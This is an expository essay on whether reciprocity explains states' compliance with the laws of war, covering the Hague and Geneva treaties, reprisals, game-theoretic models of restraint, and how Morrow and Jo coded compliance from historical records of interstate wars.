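# Reciprocity and compliance with the laws of war in interstate conflicts

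## The treaties, and what reciprocity means in law and in conduct

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, govern how states may fight, including whom soldiers may attack, which weapons they may use, and how they must treat an enemy who has surrendered. Some of the rules are written in treaties. Others are customary, which means that states follow them in practice and regard them as legally binding. A different body of law governs whether a state had any right to start the war. The two apply independently, so an aggressor and its victim owe each other's prisoners the same treatment.

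These rules are unusual because no authority above the warring parties can enforce them during the fighting, whereas a court can enforce a contract between firms. Under Article 3 of the *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907), a state that breaks the rules owes compensation "if the case demands", but the article names no court that could order payment. Tribunals have sometimes tried individuals after a war, as the Allied tribunal did at Nuremberg, but most defendants came from the losing side. Keeping the rules during a war takes resources, since prisoners must be fed and guarded, and breaking them can look like the quicker way to win. The question is why states at war sometimes keep them anyway.

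The usual explanation for compliance is reciprocity, meaning that each side holds back because it wants the other to do the same. Peeler (2016), in *Expectations of Reciprocity in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes two classic statements of this view. The international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht thought it impossible to imagine a war in which the rules bound one side and benefited only the other. Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, went further and held that the rules had a chance of being observed only if both sides understood the duty as mutual.

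Both statements blur the distinction between legal and behavioural reciprocity, which matters for all the evidence. Legal reciprocity is a treaty rule under which a state's duty lapses if the enemy never joined the treaty, or joined it and broke it. Behavioural reciprocity is a pattern of conduct in which armies answer restraint with restraint and violations with violations, whatever the treaty's terms. Either can exist without the other, so behavioural reciprocity may have survived even though states removed most legal reciprocity from their treaties over the twentieth century.

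### The main treaties

States adopted most of the treaty law on six occasions between 1899 and 1977. Delegates to the First Peace Conference at The Hague adopted the *Convention (II) with Respect to the Laws and Customs of War* in 1899, with annexed regulations on war on land. Under these regulations, a captor must treat prisoners humanely and, unless the two sides agree otherwise, feed them as it feeds its own troops. Armies may not use poison, declare that they will give no quarter, or bombard undefended towns. A second conference revised the text lightly in 1907.

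The gas protocol of 1925 is barely a page long. It bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but leaves states free to make and stockpile them (Zanders 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). The *Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War* (1929) is far longer and more detailed. For example, it normally limits a day's march for new captives to 20 kilometres. It also allows something close to inspection, since delegates of a neutral "protecting Power" may enter any camp and, as a rule, talk to prisoners without witnesses.

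After the Second World War, states replaced and extended this law with the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. In 1977 they added two Additional Protocols, one for international conflicts and one for civil wars.

| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Subject | Does the duty depend on the enemy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention II | 29 July 1899 | 4 September 1900 | War on land, including prisoners and occupation | Yes: it lapses once a non-party joins either side |
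| Hague Convention IV | 18 October 1907 | 26 January 1910 | The same, revised | Yes: every belligerent must be a party |
| Geneva gas protocol | 17 June 1925 | 8 February 1928 | Use of chemical and bacteriological weapons | Yes: it binds parties toward each other, and many reserved a right to retaliate |
| Geneva prisoners convention | 27 July 1929 | 19 June 1931 | Prisoners of war | On membership only |
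| Four Geneva Conventions | 12 August 1949 | 21 October 1950 | Wounded on land; wounded and shipwrecked at sea; prisoners; civilians | Hardly: parties owe respect "in all circumstances" |
| Additional Protocols I and II | 8 June 1977 | 7 December 1978 | International conflicts (I); civil wars (II) | Hardly, and Protocol I widens the ban on reprisals |

### Signing, ratifying and reserving

A treaty usually binds a state only once the state ratifies it, which can be long after it signs. The United States followed the ordinary sequence with the 1907 convention. Delegates signed at The Hague in October 1907, the Senate consented in March 1908, and the President ratified the convention in February 1909. The United States deposited its ratification with the Dutch government in November 1909, along with the other early ratifiers, and the convention came into force for that group sixty days later.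 A state that did not sign can join later by notifying its adhesion, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

The delay between signing a treaty and ratifying it sometimes matters more than the signature. The United States signed the gas protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until 10 April 1975, so it fought the Second World War, Korea and nearly all of Vietnam as a signatory but not a party. The political scientist James Morrow treats ratification as a public signal of how a state intends to fight, which is one reason statistical studies count ratifications rather than signatures.

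A state may also ratify with a reservation, a declaration that changes what the treaty requires of it. Many states attached reservations to the gas protocol. According to NTI (an American organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction), France declared on ratifying in 1926 that the protocol bound it only toward other parties, and that it would be free of its obligations toward any enemy whose forces or allies ignored them. ProCon's list of parties shows the same two conditions for the Soviet Union (1928) and the United Kingdom (1930). The American reservation of 1975 is narrower. It allows the United States to retaliate in kind with chemical agents but leaves the ban on bacteriological weapons in place. Because so many states made reservations of this sort, the parties had in effect promised each other only that they would not use gas first.

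### How the law stopped depending on the enemy

The Hague conventions contain the bluntest form of legal reciprocity. Under Article 2 of the 1907 text, the rules "do not apply except between Contracting Powers", and then only if every belligerent is a party. Lawyers call this the *si omnes* ("if all") clause. It would have appealed to a general staff that did not want to fight a coalition with one unbound member. But it also meant that a single small ally that had not ratified the convention could release all the great powers from their duties to one another.

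A note printed with the Second International Peace Conference's *Convention (IV) Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907) lists seventeen states that ratified the 1899 version but never ratified the 1907 one. They include Serbia and Montenegro, which were both at war by early August 1914. Read literally, Article 2 therefore meant that the 1907 convention did not apply to the First World War. Many of the belligerents were still linked by the 1899 convention, but it depended on a clause that was almost as fragile.

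Custom eventually closed this gap from outside the treaties. The preambles of 1899 and 1907 already placed people in situations that the regulations did not cover under the protection of general principles of international law. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal went much further and held that by 1939 all civilized nations recognised the Hague rules on land war as declaring existing custom, so that the rules bound even states outside the convention. (This was a judgment given after the war, of course. It tells us little about what a general in 1939 believed he owed to a non-party.)

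The 1925 gas protocol (*Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases*) has no *si omnes* clause, but it is conditional in two other ways. Its preamble looks forward to a universal prohibition, while in the operative paragraph the parties only "agree to be bound as between themselves". Zanders reads this as a contract under which a party owes nothing to an enemy outside the protocol, and if one belligerent uses gas, another party in the war may respond with gas. The reservations made both conditions explicit.

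Legal reciprocity survived longest in the rules on chemical and biological weapons. It faded with two disarmament treaties, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Their parties undertake never to acquire or keep the weapons, whatever other states do, and the 1993 convention also expressly bans the use of chemical weapons. A state that has made this promise cannot consistently reserve a right to retaliate with such weapons, and most parties have since withdrawn their reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which had 146 parties in April 2025.

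For prisoners, the change came earlier, in Article 82 of the 1929 convention. It required the parties to respect the convention "in all circumstances" and, if one belligerent was not a party, kept the convention in force among those that were. A non-party's entry into the war therefore no longer released the parties from their obligations to each other. But a party still owed nothing under the treaty to prisoners from a state that had not joined it.

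The prisoners of war convention dropped the *si omnes* clause in 1929. Writers often date the clause's abolition to 1949, which is a fair summary for the Geneva Conventions as a body. Peeler's *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* uses the 1949 date, as does an article in the ILA Reporter, an Australian publication on international law.

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 open with the same two articles. In the first, Common Article 1, the parties undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions in all circumstances. The Lieber Institute's *Common Article 1 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions* notes that the words "to ensure respect" were new, and the negotiating record indicates that states meant them to widen the duty. Under the interpretation in the ILA Reporter, a state now owes compliance to every other party, not just to its enemy as part of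 a bargain. A state far from the fighting thus has a legal interest in how two others treat their captives.

Under Common Article 2, the conventions apply in any declared war or other armed conflict between parties, even if one of them does not recognise a state of war. The article keeps the 1929 rule for wars that include a non-party, and adds that the parties must also observe the conventions toward the non-party if it "accepts and applies" them. This condition is a remnant of legal reciprocity, but it has little practical effect now that every state has ratified the 1949 conventions. Universal ratification also complicates research, since nearly every recent war is between two ratifiers. Fewer states have ratified the 1977 protocols. *The updated Commentary on the First Geneva Convention* describes Protocol II as narrower in scope and short of universal ratification, and the United States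 has signed Protocol I without ratifying it.

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows parties, in certain conditions, to suspend or end a treaty when another party commits a serious, or "material", breach. Applied to prisoners, this rule would have restored the reciprocity that the drafters at Geneva had removed. Article 60(5) therefore exempts provisions that protect people in treaties "of a humanitarian character". In its commentary, the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and monitors this law) concludes that a state can leave a Geneva Convention only by formally denouncing it, even after a material breach by the enemy. No state has done so since the conventions came into force in 1950, and a state that did would still have to follow customary law.

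### Reprisals

A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits in response to an enemy violation, to make the enemy return to the rules. This purpose distinguishes it from revenge. A reprisal also differs from the lapse of a treaty, because the rule stays in force and the state breaks it deliberately and temporarily. With no police to enforce the rules, states long accepted reprisals as the method of enforcement. The Lieber Code of 1863, the Union army's code of conduct in the American Civil War, permitted them under certain conditions.

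Reprisals can harm people who had no part in the original violation. If one side starves its captives and the other responds by cutting rations, hunger falls on soldiers who starved nobody and who can no longer influence their own government. Article 2 of the 1929 convention therefore banned reprisals against prisoners. The 1949 conventions extended the ban to the wounded, the shipwrecked and civilians in enemy hands, and Protocol I extended it to attacks on civilians generally. The law has not abolished reprisals altogether, though authors sometimes write as if it had. These bans protect particular classes of people, so they do not cover, for instance, an otherwise unlawful measure against enemy troops in the field.

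### Whether reciprocity went away

Bryan Peeler, a political scientist at the University of Manitoba, has argued for a decade against the view that states have agreed to follow the rules whatever their opponents do, so reciprocity no longer conditions the law. He calls this view the "humanization of humanitarian law", after the lawyer Theodor Meron. In the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025), he grants that the texts reject conditional restraint but maintains that governments still reason in conditional terms. For example, the United States and Britain resisted prisoner-of-war status for irregular fighters in the 1977 protocols because they doubted that such fighters would reciprocate.

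Peeler starts from a distinction that Robert Keohane, a scholar of international relations, draws between specific and diffuse reciprocity. Specific reciprocity is a direct exchange in which each party complies because the other does. Diffuse reciprocity is a looser expectation that good conduct will bring some return over time, perhaps from allies or onlookers rather than the enemy. Peeler divides specific reciprocity into legal reciprocity, which states write into treaties, and strategic reciprocity, which they use as a policy whatever the treaties require. Strategic reciprocity can be negative (a violation for a violation) or positive, as when a government extends protections it does not think it owes in the hope that the enemy will do the same. He adds that some reciprocity also remains within the law, in the secondary rules that determine which conflicts and fighters the protections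 cover.

Peeler's main test is American policy on captured insurgents. He expected the United States to grant prisoner-of-war status when a group could do it serious harm, above all by holding many American captives, and to refuse otherwise. In Vietnam, the United States gave the status to Viet Cong detainees even though the Viet Cong did not follow the rules. Peeler attributes the decision to concern for Americans in enemy hands. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States refused the status to Taliban and al Qaeda detainees. Those groups held few Americans, and officials argued openly that fighters who ignored the law were not entitled to its protection.

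The contrast fits his prediction, but it rests on two cases from one country, decades apart, with different officials and very different enemies. Neither decision concerned the soldiers of a state that had ratified the same treaty, so the cases are only indirect evidence about wars between states.

Humanitarian lawyers object on other grounds. The founders of the Red Cross movement feared that the law would lose its moral purpose if care for a wounded man depended on his government's conduct. The drafters of the 1949 Geneva Conventions had fresh reason to distrust any rule that let a government excuse cruelty by saying the other side started it. Peeler answers in the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026) that reciprocity can mean recognising the enemy as someone capable of restraint, and need not mean retaliation. He thinks the worst violations come when one side denies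 the other that recognition, and he argues that the ban on reprisals redirected reciprocity rather than ending it.

The two camps are partly answering different questions. A duty can be unconditional in law and morals even if armies' conduct depends on what the enemy does, and evidence of tit-for-tat in war would not refute the view that it is wrong. Peeler's broad definition of reciprocity covers both a state that mistreats prisoners in return for mistreatment and one that treats them well regardless, for the sake of its reputation. With a definition that broad, hardly any behaviour could count against the thesis. The prediction about costs and captives avoids this problem because it could have proved false. So does the narrower claim of behavioural reciprocity, that one side's conduct on a given subject tracks the other's.

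### Terms for counting

To look for that pattern across many wars, researchers have to divide the wars into comparable units. A warring pair is two states that fight each other in a given war. Each pair is counted as two directed pairs, one for each side's conduct toward the other, because the sides may behave differently. An issue area is one subject of the rules, such as prisoners, chemical weapons or the treatment of civilians.

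Ratification is joint when both states in a pair have ratified the treaty on a given issue, and one-sided when only one has. A pair's status can differ between issues within the same war. When the United States and Germany fought from 1941 to 1945, both had ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, but only Germany had ratified the gas protocol, so the pair counts as joint on prisoners and one-sided on gas.

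Morrow and his co-author Hyeran Jo also rate conduct on a four-level scale of full compliance, high compliance, low compliance and noncompliance. If both sides in a war score badly, that alone does not show that either was responding to the other, because a bitter war could have pushed both into the same conduct independently. Each side's first violation, meaning its earliest dated breach in an issue area, is therefore useful because it at least shows the order of events.

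Even when the date of a breach is known, the government's intent may not be clear. The record can look the same whether a guard shot a prisoner on orders or against them, and the enemy may have no better way to tell the difference. Researchers use the term "noise" for such errors in interpreting the other side's conduct.

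## Models of why warring states keep rules that no one enforces

Game theorists usually study cooperation without an enforcer through the repeated prisoners' dilemma. In each round, two sides each choose whether to keep a rule or break it. Suppose a side earns 5 when it breaks the rule against an enemy that keeps it, 3 when both keep it, 1 when both break it, and 0 when it alone keeps it. In any single round, a side earns more by breaking the rule, whatever the enemy does. Two sides that consider only the current round therefore both break it and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept it.

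Repetition matters because a violation in one round can leave the violator worse off in later rounds. Let d be the weight a side puts on the next round relative to the present one, so that d = 0.9 means it values the next round 90 per cent as much. Suppose both sides follow grim trigger, under which each keeps the rule until it discovers a violation and then breaks it in every later round. Suppose also that discovery takes k rounds.

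A side that always keeps the rule earns 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A side that starts cheating earns 5 for k rounds and 1 in every round after that, which adds up to

5(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) + dᵏ/(1 − d)

After multiplying both totals by (1 − d), restraint pays at least as well as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4dᵏ, or

dᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If the enemy discovers the cheating after one round, d must be at least 0.5. If discovery takes four rounds, d must be about 0.84, and if it takes ten, about 0.93. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition in continuous time, with trade and arms control deals in mind. In his version, only the product of the delay and the state's impatience matters, so if the delay is halved, a state can be twice as impatient and still keep the deal. A state would gain nothing by cheating if the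 enemy discovered it and responded instantly.

The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If cheating yielded 9 instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. If mutual violation were much worse, at −5 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 0.2, so even a fairly impatient side would keep the rule.

In wartime, d also has to include the chance that there will be a next round. If a war has a 30 per cent chance of ending in any given round, d cannot exceed 0.7. A d of 0.7 is enough to support restraint when discovery takes one round, but not when it takes two, since 0.7² is 0.49. Delay is a bigger problem for some rules than for others. Troops under a gas attack know about it at once, whereas prison camps lie behind enemy lines. In this model, the neutral inspectors in the 1929 prisoners convention are a way to reduce k. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, had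 already listed the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the conditions that make cooperation more likely. The calculation above assumes that the enemy interprets a violation correctly once it sees it, which becomes doubtful when soldiers break rules against orders.

### Which limit is in force

In the repeated game, restraint is possible but not guaranteed. Permanent mutual violation is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Each side does best to violate if it expects the other to do so.

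In draft chapters for IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a seminar series at New York University, Morrow says that in an equilibrium, the sides' actions must be best replies to each other, and the sides must share an expectation about which equilibrium they are playing. He calls this shared expectation a common conjecture. In his account, a treaty puts the common conjecture in writing publicly, so that each side knows what the other is likely to do and complies out of self-interest.

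Writing a limit down is useful because many different limits could be stable. In *Order within Anarchy* (2014), Morrow gives the example of German medics in the Second World War, who sometimes killed their own dying men to end their suffering. American medics did not. If a German medic had killed a wounded American in his care, each side could have believed it was following the rules. Morrow also uses ice hockey as an analogy. North American professionals fight often but follow unwritten codes, while fights in international hockey are rare but unrestrained.

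The sinking of the *General Belgrano* shows what can happen when a limit on fighting comes from one side's announcement instead of a text both sides have agreed on. In April 1982 Britain declared a 200-mile exclusion zone around the Falkland Islands, inside which it would attack Argentine warships. On 2 May, after the government had changed its rules of engagement, a British submarine sank the cruiser outside the zone, killing more than 300 men. The cruiser had orders to stay out of the zone. According to the IILJ draft, no treaty obliged Britain to leave ships outside it alone, and the lawyer Howard Levie concluded that the attack was lawful. Many people still felt that Britain had acted unfairly.

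Written rules also leave gaps. The Hague rules of 1899 banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas, so in 1915 Germany released gas from cylinders and claimed this was legal. Within eighteen months Germany, Britain and France were all firing gas shells, which the rules plainly banned.

States also have to agree on a limit before they can enforce it, and Fearon mainly argues that this bargaining stage interacts with enforcement. When states care more about the future, they can enforce more deals, but they also have more to gain from a better deal and so more reason to hold out for it. Lopsided deals are harder to enforce because the side with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat. If states expect a rule to be unenforceable, they have no reason to negotiate seriously about it. The laws of war that reached a treaty may therefore be the ones that states expected to keep anyway, in which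 case good compliance is weak evidence of what the treaties added.

### Ratification as a signal

Morrow thinks that ratification shows which states accept a limit and screens out those that do not. One reason is that a government that wants its soldiers to commit violations also wants them to expect violations from the enemy, and ratifying would lead them to expect compliance instead. Ratification may also expose a leader to audience costs, the penalties at home or abroad for breaking a public commitment.

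Japan fits this account. It signed the 1929 convention on prisoners of war but didn't ratify it. Early in 1942, under pressure from the United States and its allies, it promised to apply the convention with the necessary changes. Japan fell far short of that promise, so its failure to ratify was the better guide to its conduct.

But a government that plans to cheat also has a motive to ratify, because in the repeated game the payoff of 5 is available only against an enemy that is holding back, and ratifying can lull the enemy into doing so. Iraq and Iran were both parties to the 1925 gas protocol, yet Iraq used gas on a large scale in the 1980s. Ratification can separate honest governments from dishonest ones only if the dishonest face some extra penalty for breaking a treaty they have ratified. That may be why Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, treats ratification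 as a signal of intent when it comes from a democracy, where the public can more easily punish a leader.

The information a state reveals by ratifying a treaty may also become outdated over the decades. Chilton makes this point in *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, and it matters for treaties as old and as widely ratified as the 1949 Geneva Conventions. He adds that if Morrow is right, pressing reluctant governments to ratify is a mistake, because it makes every government's ratification less informative.

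### War as a series of battles

Morrow has three linked models, covering soldiers on the battlefield, discipline within an army, and the two warring governments. The third sets out when a government would order violations. *Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009) adapts it from an earlier model of war by the political scientist Alastair Smith.

Morrow models a war as a marker on a line of points numbered from 0 to N. Country A wins completely if the marker reaches N, and country B wins completely if it reaches 0. Each battle moves the marker one point toward the winner's end. A wins each battle with probability q, which both sides know. Every battle reduces both sides' payoffs, and before each one either side can quit and hand over the stakes, which are worth 1 to each of them. In the equilibria Morrow studies, each side fights until the marker has moved far enough against it, then quits.

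Next, each government chooses what share of its soldiers will commit violations in the coming battle. If all of A's soldiers do so, A's chance of winning rises by r. Violations by B lower A's chance in the same way. Violations also raise the costs of fighting for both the victim and the violator. The violator's extra cost is u.

Let V(n) be the value to A of standing at point n. Winning this battle instead of losing it is worth V(n+1) − V(n−1) to A. Violations add r to the chance of that gain and cost u, so A orders them when

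V(n+1) − V(n−1) > u/r

The benefit and cost of violating the rules both grow in proportion to the number of soldiers who violate them, so the government does best by ordering either all of its soldiers to do so or none.

The left side of the inequality grows as A gets closer to victory. To show why with invented numbers, suppose two equal armies are fighting along a line from 0 to 5, each battle inflicts losses on each side equal to 0.02 of the stakes, and neither side has committed a violation so far.

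| Steps A still needs for victory | Value of A's position | Value to A of winning this battle instead of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

If violations would raise A's chance of winning a battle by ten percentage points and reduce its payoff by 0.04, the threshold u/r is 0.4. A keeps the rule when it is three or four steps from victory and breaks it when it is one or two steps away. B does the same as it nears its own victory. When A needs one more step, winning the battle is worth 0.52 to A but only 0.28 to B, because a win for A would end the war, while a win for B would mostly lead to more fighting from a bad position.

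Two predictions about timing follow. If a government would gain from violations at the start of the war, it has no reason to wait, because it gives up that gain in each battle it fights within the rules. First violations should therefore come early. If violations would not benefit either side at the start, they become worthwhile for whichever side gets close to winning, so a late first violation should come from the winner. This contradicts the common belief that losing states break the rules in desperation. Morrow allows one exception, for a leader so near defeat that he does not expect to survive to face any audience.

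Morrow's opening example of deliberate violation is hard to reconcile with the prediction. Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, but outside experts first documented its use of gas in March 1984, after Iran had carried the war into Iraq. Morrow says Iraq was trying to make up for its weakening position. However, Iran had alleged gas attacks within the first two months of the war, and if those allegations were true, the case fits the early pattern. One war cannot settle whether the prediction holds, but this one shows how much the timing evidence depends on which report of a violation a researcher accepts as the first.

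### When a pact made before the war can hold

So far each government has decided alone. The two sides could instead agree before the war not to commit violations, with each threatening to answer a violation in kind in the next battle. Whether this works depends on who gains from violations.

Reciprocity can enforce a pact only when the two sides face a prisoners' dilemma, in which both are tempted to violate the rules but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual violation. If neither side gains from its own violations, they need no pact. If only one side gains, a pact will not restrain it, because the other side would hurt itself by retaliating and so its threat is not credible. If both sides gain, a pact can still fail when one of them does better in a war without rules than in a restrained one, because the enemy then has nothing to threaten it with.

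Even then the pact has a weak moment, when one side is a single victory away from winning the war. That side will keep the pact if

(1 − q) × (loss from mutual violation) ≥ r × (gain from winning now) − u

The left side of the condition is the chance that the state loses the battle despite keeping the rules, multiplied by how much worse its position would then be in a round of mutual violation. The right side is what the state gains by cheating, where "gain from winning now" means the difference between victory and having to fight on under retaliation. If the condition holds here, one round of retaliation is enough to deter the state throughout the war.

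The condition is harder for a strong side to meet. An army that wins half its battles has a 50 per cent chance of having to fight on, while one that wins four in five has a 20 per cent chance. The stronger side is therefore more likely to break the pact, other things being equal. The model also assumes that the victim can respond in the next battle. Any delay in discovering a violation would weaken the threat of retaliation, as it does in the simple repeated game. Morrow regards such pacts as weaker than real treaties, which he thinks add audience costs to the fear of retaliation.

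### What Morrow expects to find

Chilton counts seven hypotheses in *Order within Anarchy*. These are the main ones:

- Compliance is highest when both sides have ratified the relevant treaty.
- The two sides' conduct on an issue also matches most closely when both have ratified.
- Compliance is lower on average where control over violations is decentralized or monitoring is costly.
- First violations tend to come early in a war.
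- When a first violation comes late, the winning side is more likely to have committed it.

The predictions about timing follow from the battle model, but those about ratification come from the broader argument about shared expectations, since the model's equations do not include ratification. A finding that joint ratification matters would therefore support that argument but provide little evidence about the battle model, and the reverse holds for timing. In the battle model, the stronger side is more likely to cheat. When he turns to the data, however, Morrow notes that a much stronger side might hold back because it expects to win anyway, and he leaves the overall effect of relative power open.

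### The rival theories

Realists hold that power and interest drive relations between states. Applying this view to law, the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner describe international law as "a product of state self-interest" rather than a limit on it, in a line quoted in the IILJ draft. They accept that law can clarify positions and help states reach mutually beneficial deals, but deny that it has any independent force. The political scientist John Mearsheimer goes further and doubts that institutions can stop states from pursuing short-term power.

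The opposing camp thinks that norms can constrain states. Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape politics, argue that a state's identity affects what it wants, so a government that sees its country as law-abiding may not consider killing prisoners an option. The lawyer Thomas Franck emphasized legitimacy. He thought that states feel a stronger pull to comply with a rule when it is clear, when they publicly affirm it and apply it consistently, and when it fits into a larger body of law.

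Morrow thinks realists and constructivists are each partly right. To rule out any effect of shared expectations, a realist would have to claim that the game between states has only one equilibrium, or only hostile ones. Constructivists do not say which norms would fail because states have no self-interest in following them. They also risk arguing in a circle if they infer a norm from how states behave and then use it to explain that behaviour.

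The three views lead to different expectations about the record of past wars:

| Situation | Law reflects interest | Shared expectations (Morrow) | Norms bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one side has ratified | Ratification makes no difference once military advantage is accounted for | Little extra restraint | The ratifier holds back anyway |
| Both have ratified | Better conduct only because states ratify rules that suit them | Better conduct, and a closer match between the sides | Better conduct on both sides |
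| The enemy violates first | Retaliation when it pays | Retaliation, more reliably if both have ratified | Many states keep the rule |
| No treaty is in force | Conduct depends on military advantage | Weaker restraint and a looser match | Restraint if the norm is widely accepted |

Evidence of reciprocity alone is not enough to choose between the first two columns. Posner (2013), in *Human Rights, the Laws of War, and Reciprocity*, himself argues that reciprocity can make the laws of war enforce themselves, unlike human rights law. In *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, Posner also reads Morrow's book as describing governments that follow the law when it serves them and violate it when it puts either side at a disadvantage, which is close to the battle model's account of lopsided pacts. Posner and Morrow disagree about whether a public treaty changes what states expect of each other, and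 so how they act, or only records what they would have done without it.

The most useful comparison is between wars in which both sides had ratified the relevant treaty and wars in which only one had, with military advantage held as constant as the records allow. The test is still imperfect because states may choose to ratify the treaties they already intend to keep.

No treaty written specifically to regulate aerial bombing has entered into force, although norms against the indiscriminate bombing of civilians have long existed. If an attacker refrained from such bombing when it had the aircraft to do it and something to gain, that would support the view that norms bind states without their formal consent.

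## Measuring compliance from historical records

Researchers need to know how well each side behaved before they can compare wars under joint ratification with wars under one-sided ratification. Morrow and Jo (2006), in *Compliance with the Laws of War*, rated conduct from histories and press reports, and Morrow explains the method at length in the 2009 IILJ draft. The data cover interstate wars from the Boxer Rebellion (begun in 1899) to the Gulf War of 1991, as listed by Correlates of War, an academic project that catalogues wars.

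Each record rates one directed pair on one issue area, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War, for the whole time the two states fought. The nine issue areas are aerial bombing, armistices and ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct on the high seas, prisoners of war, the wounded, and declarations of war. Morrow analyses declarations separately because they matter only at the outbreak of a war and give no opportunity for reciprocity, so the totals below cover the other eight.

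### From wars to records

Morrow and Jo had to split large wars into pairs of opposing states. In the First World War, eleven Allied states faced four Central Powers, which gives 44 possible pairs. They removed pairs that never fought each other, such as the United States and Bulgaria. They also merged states that fought under a single command, reasoning that such states had no separate policies. Portuguese troops served under British command, so Portugal's conduct counts as part of Britain's.

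Each pair of warring states has its own start and end dates. The war between Germany and the Netherlands, for instance, lasts from 10 to 14 May 1940. Acts after the fighting stopped, such as a delay in sending prisoners home, do not count.

A team of research assistants then searched for evidence on each record. They preferred academic histories written decades later, since historians had often already separated real atrocities from wartime rumour. For some obscure wars they had to rely on much weaker evidence. For example, if two armies fought hard but exchanged very few prisoners at the end, the assistants inferred that the captors had killed men who surrendered or let them die.

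### Scoring conduct

The coders gave each record five scores:

| Dimension | Scale | What the scores mean |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 1–4 | No violations; minor ones; some major ones; many major ones |
| Frequency | 1–4 | None; infrequent; common; massive |
| Centralization | 1–5 | None; individuals whom their state punished; individuals who went unpunished though they broke state policy; a probable state decision; a state decision with clear evidence |
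| Legal clarity | 1–4 | None; legal status in dispute; probable violation; definite violation |
| Data quality | 1–4 | From sketchy evidence to several sources that support each other |

Morrow and Jo used the texts of treaties to separate major violations from minor ones. Killing soldiers as they surrender is a major violation of the rules on prisoners, while failing to house different nationalities separately is a minor one. Under the rules on truces, attacking someone who carries a white flag is a major violation, and using the flag as a ruse is a minor one. If a state committed both kinds, the coders coded it by its most prevalent conduct, then by the gravest, then by whatever had the best evidence.

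Multiplying magnitude by frequency gives a compliance score between 1 and 16, which Morrow groups into four levels. These are the 947 records that remain after he removes those without evidence (chemical and biological weapons are an exception, explained below):

| Compliance level | Score | What it covers | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | No reported violations | 385 | 41% |
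| High | 4–8 | Only minor violations, or infrequent major ones | 306 | 32% |
| Low | 9–12 | Frequent major violations, but the rule still has some force | 195 | 21% |
| Noncompliance | 16 | Many major violations on a massive scale | 61 | 6% |

The label "high compliance" is generous, because the state committed major violations, though infrequently, in 266 of the 306 records at that level. In the other 40, all its violations were minor. An army that occasionally shot surrendering soldiers could get this rating.

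The scores only rank conduct, so a 12 is worse than a 6 but not necessarily twice as bad. Morrow repeated his analyses with three levels and with five, and got generally similar results.

### One record from start to finish

In the autumn of 1915, German, Austro-Hungarian and Bulgarian troops overran Serbia. The retreating Serbian army forced about 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners to march with it across the mountains into Albania as winter approached. Many prisoners and many Serbs died. The scores in this example are based on the published rules and do not come from the dataset.

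Serbia's treatment of Austro-Hungarian prisoners of war included a march that killed many of them. This was a major violation of the Hague duty to treat prisoners humanely, so its magnitude is 3 or 4. There was only one march, but it involved tens of thousands of men, so a coder would probably rate frequency as common (3) or massive (4). Multiplying the two ratings gives a score between 9 and 16, which means low compliance or noncompliance. This agrees with the IILJ draft, where Morrow lists Serbia among violators whose compliance was low at best.

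An army needs orders to move 40,000 prisoners, so centralization is 4 or 5. Legal clarity is harder to judge because prisoners were entitled only to the same food as Serbian soldiers, who were dying on the same road. A coder could reasonably call this a probable violation (3) rather than a definite one (4). Morrow cites a single history for the episode, but the top score for data quality requires several agreeing sources. He dates Serbia's first violation to 18 November 1915.

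The rules limit the coder's choice, but the final level can still depend on a single judgment. If magnitude is 4, calling the violations "common" gives a score of 12, which is low compliance, while calling them "massive" gives 16, which is noncompliance.

### Missing evidence

Armies conceal atrocities, and some of these wars have no detailed history. For several issues, Morrow and Jo filled the gaps with standard values. If there is no evidence of how a side treated prisoners, civilians or the wounded, it gets a 3 for magnitude and a 2 for frequency, which is high compliance. Morrow reasons that even the best-disciplined armies kill some people they should have spared. The standard value for cultural property is also high compliance, and for conduct at sea it is full compliance, provided there was some naval fighting.

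The standard values assume fairly good behaviour, but a government that kept witnesses away from its camps might also leave no evidence. Morrow and Jo therefore gave them a data quality of 0. They also dropped an issue for a pair when both sides had only standard values, because two identical guesses would look like reciprocity. Morrow ran his main analyses in three ways. One treated all remaining records equally, another gave more weight to well-documented ones, and the third left out every case in which either side had a standard value. He reports the same main patterns in all three.

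Morrow and Jo handled chemical and biological weapons differently. If the specialist literature mentioned no use by a state, they recorded full compliance with a data quality of 2, and Morrow kept these records in the total of 947. This approach is defensible, because researchers have investigated alleged gas attacks more thoroughly than most other violations. But Morrow's breakdown by issue implies that roughly 170 of the 385 records of full compliance concern these weapons. Excluding chemical and biological weapons lowers the share of full compliance from 41 per cent to about 29 per cent.

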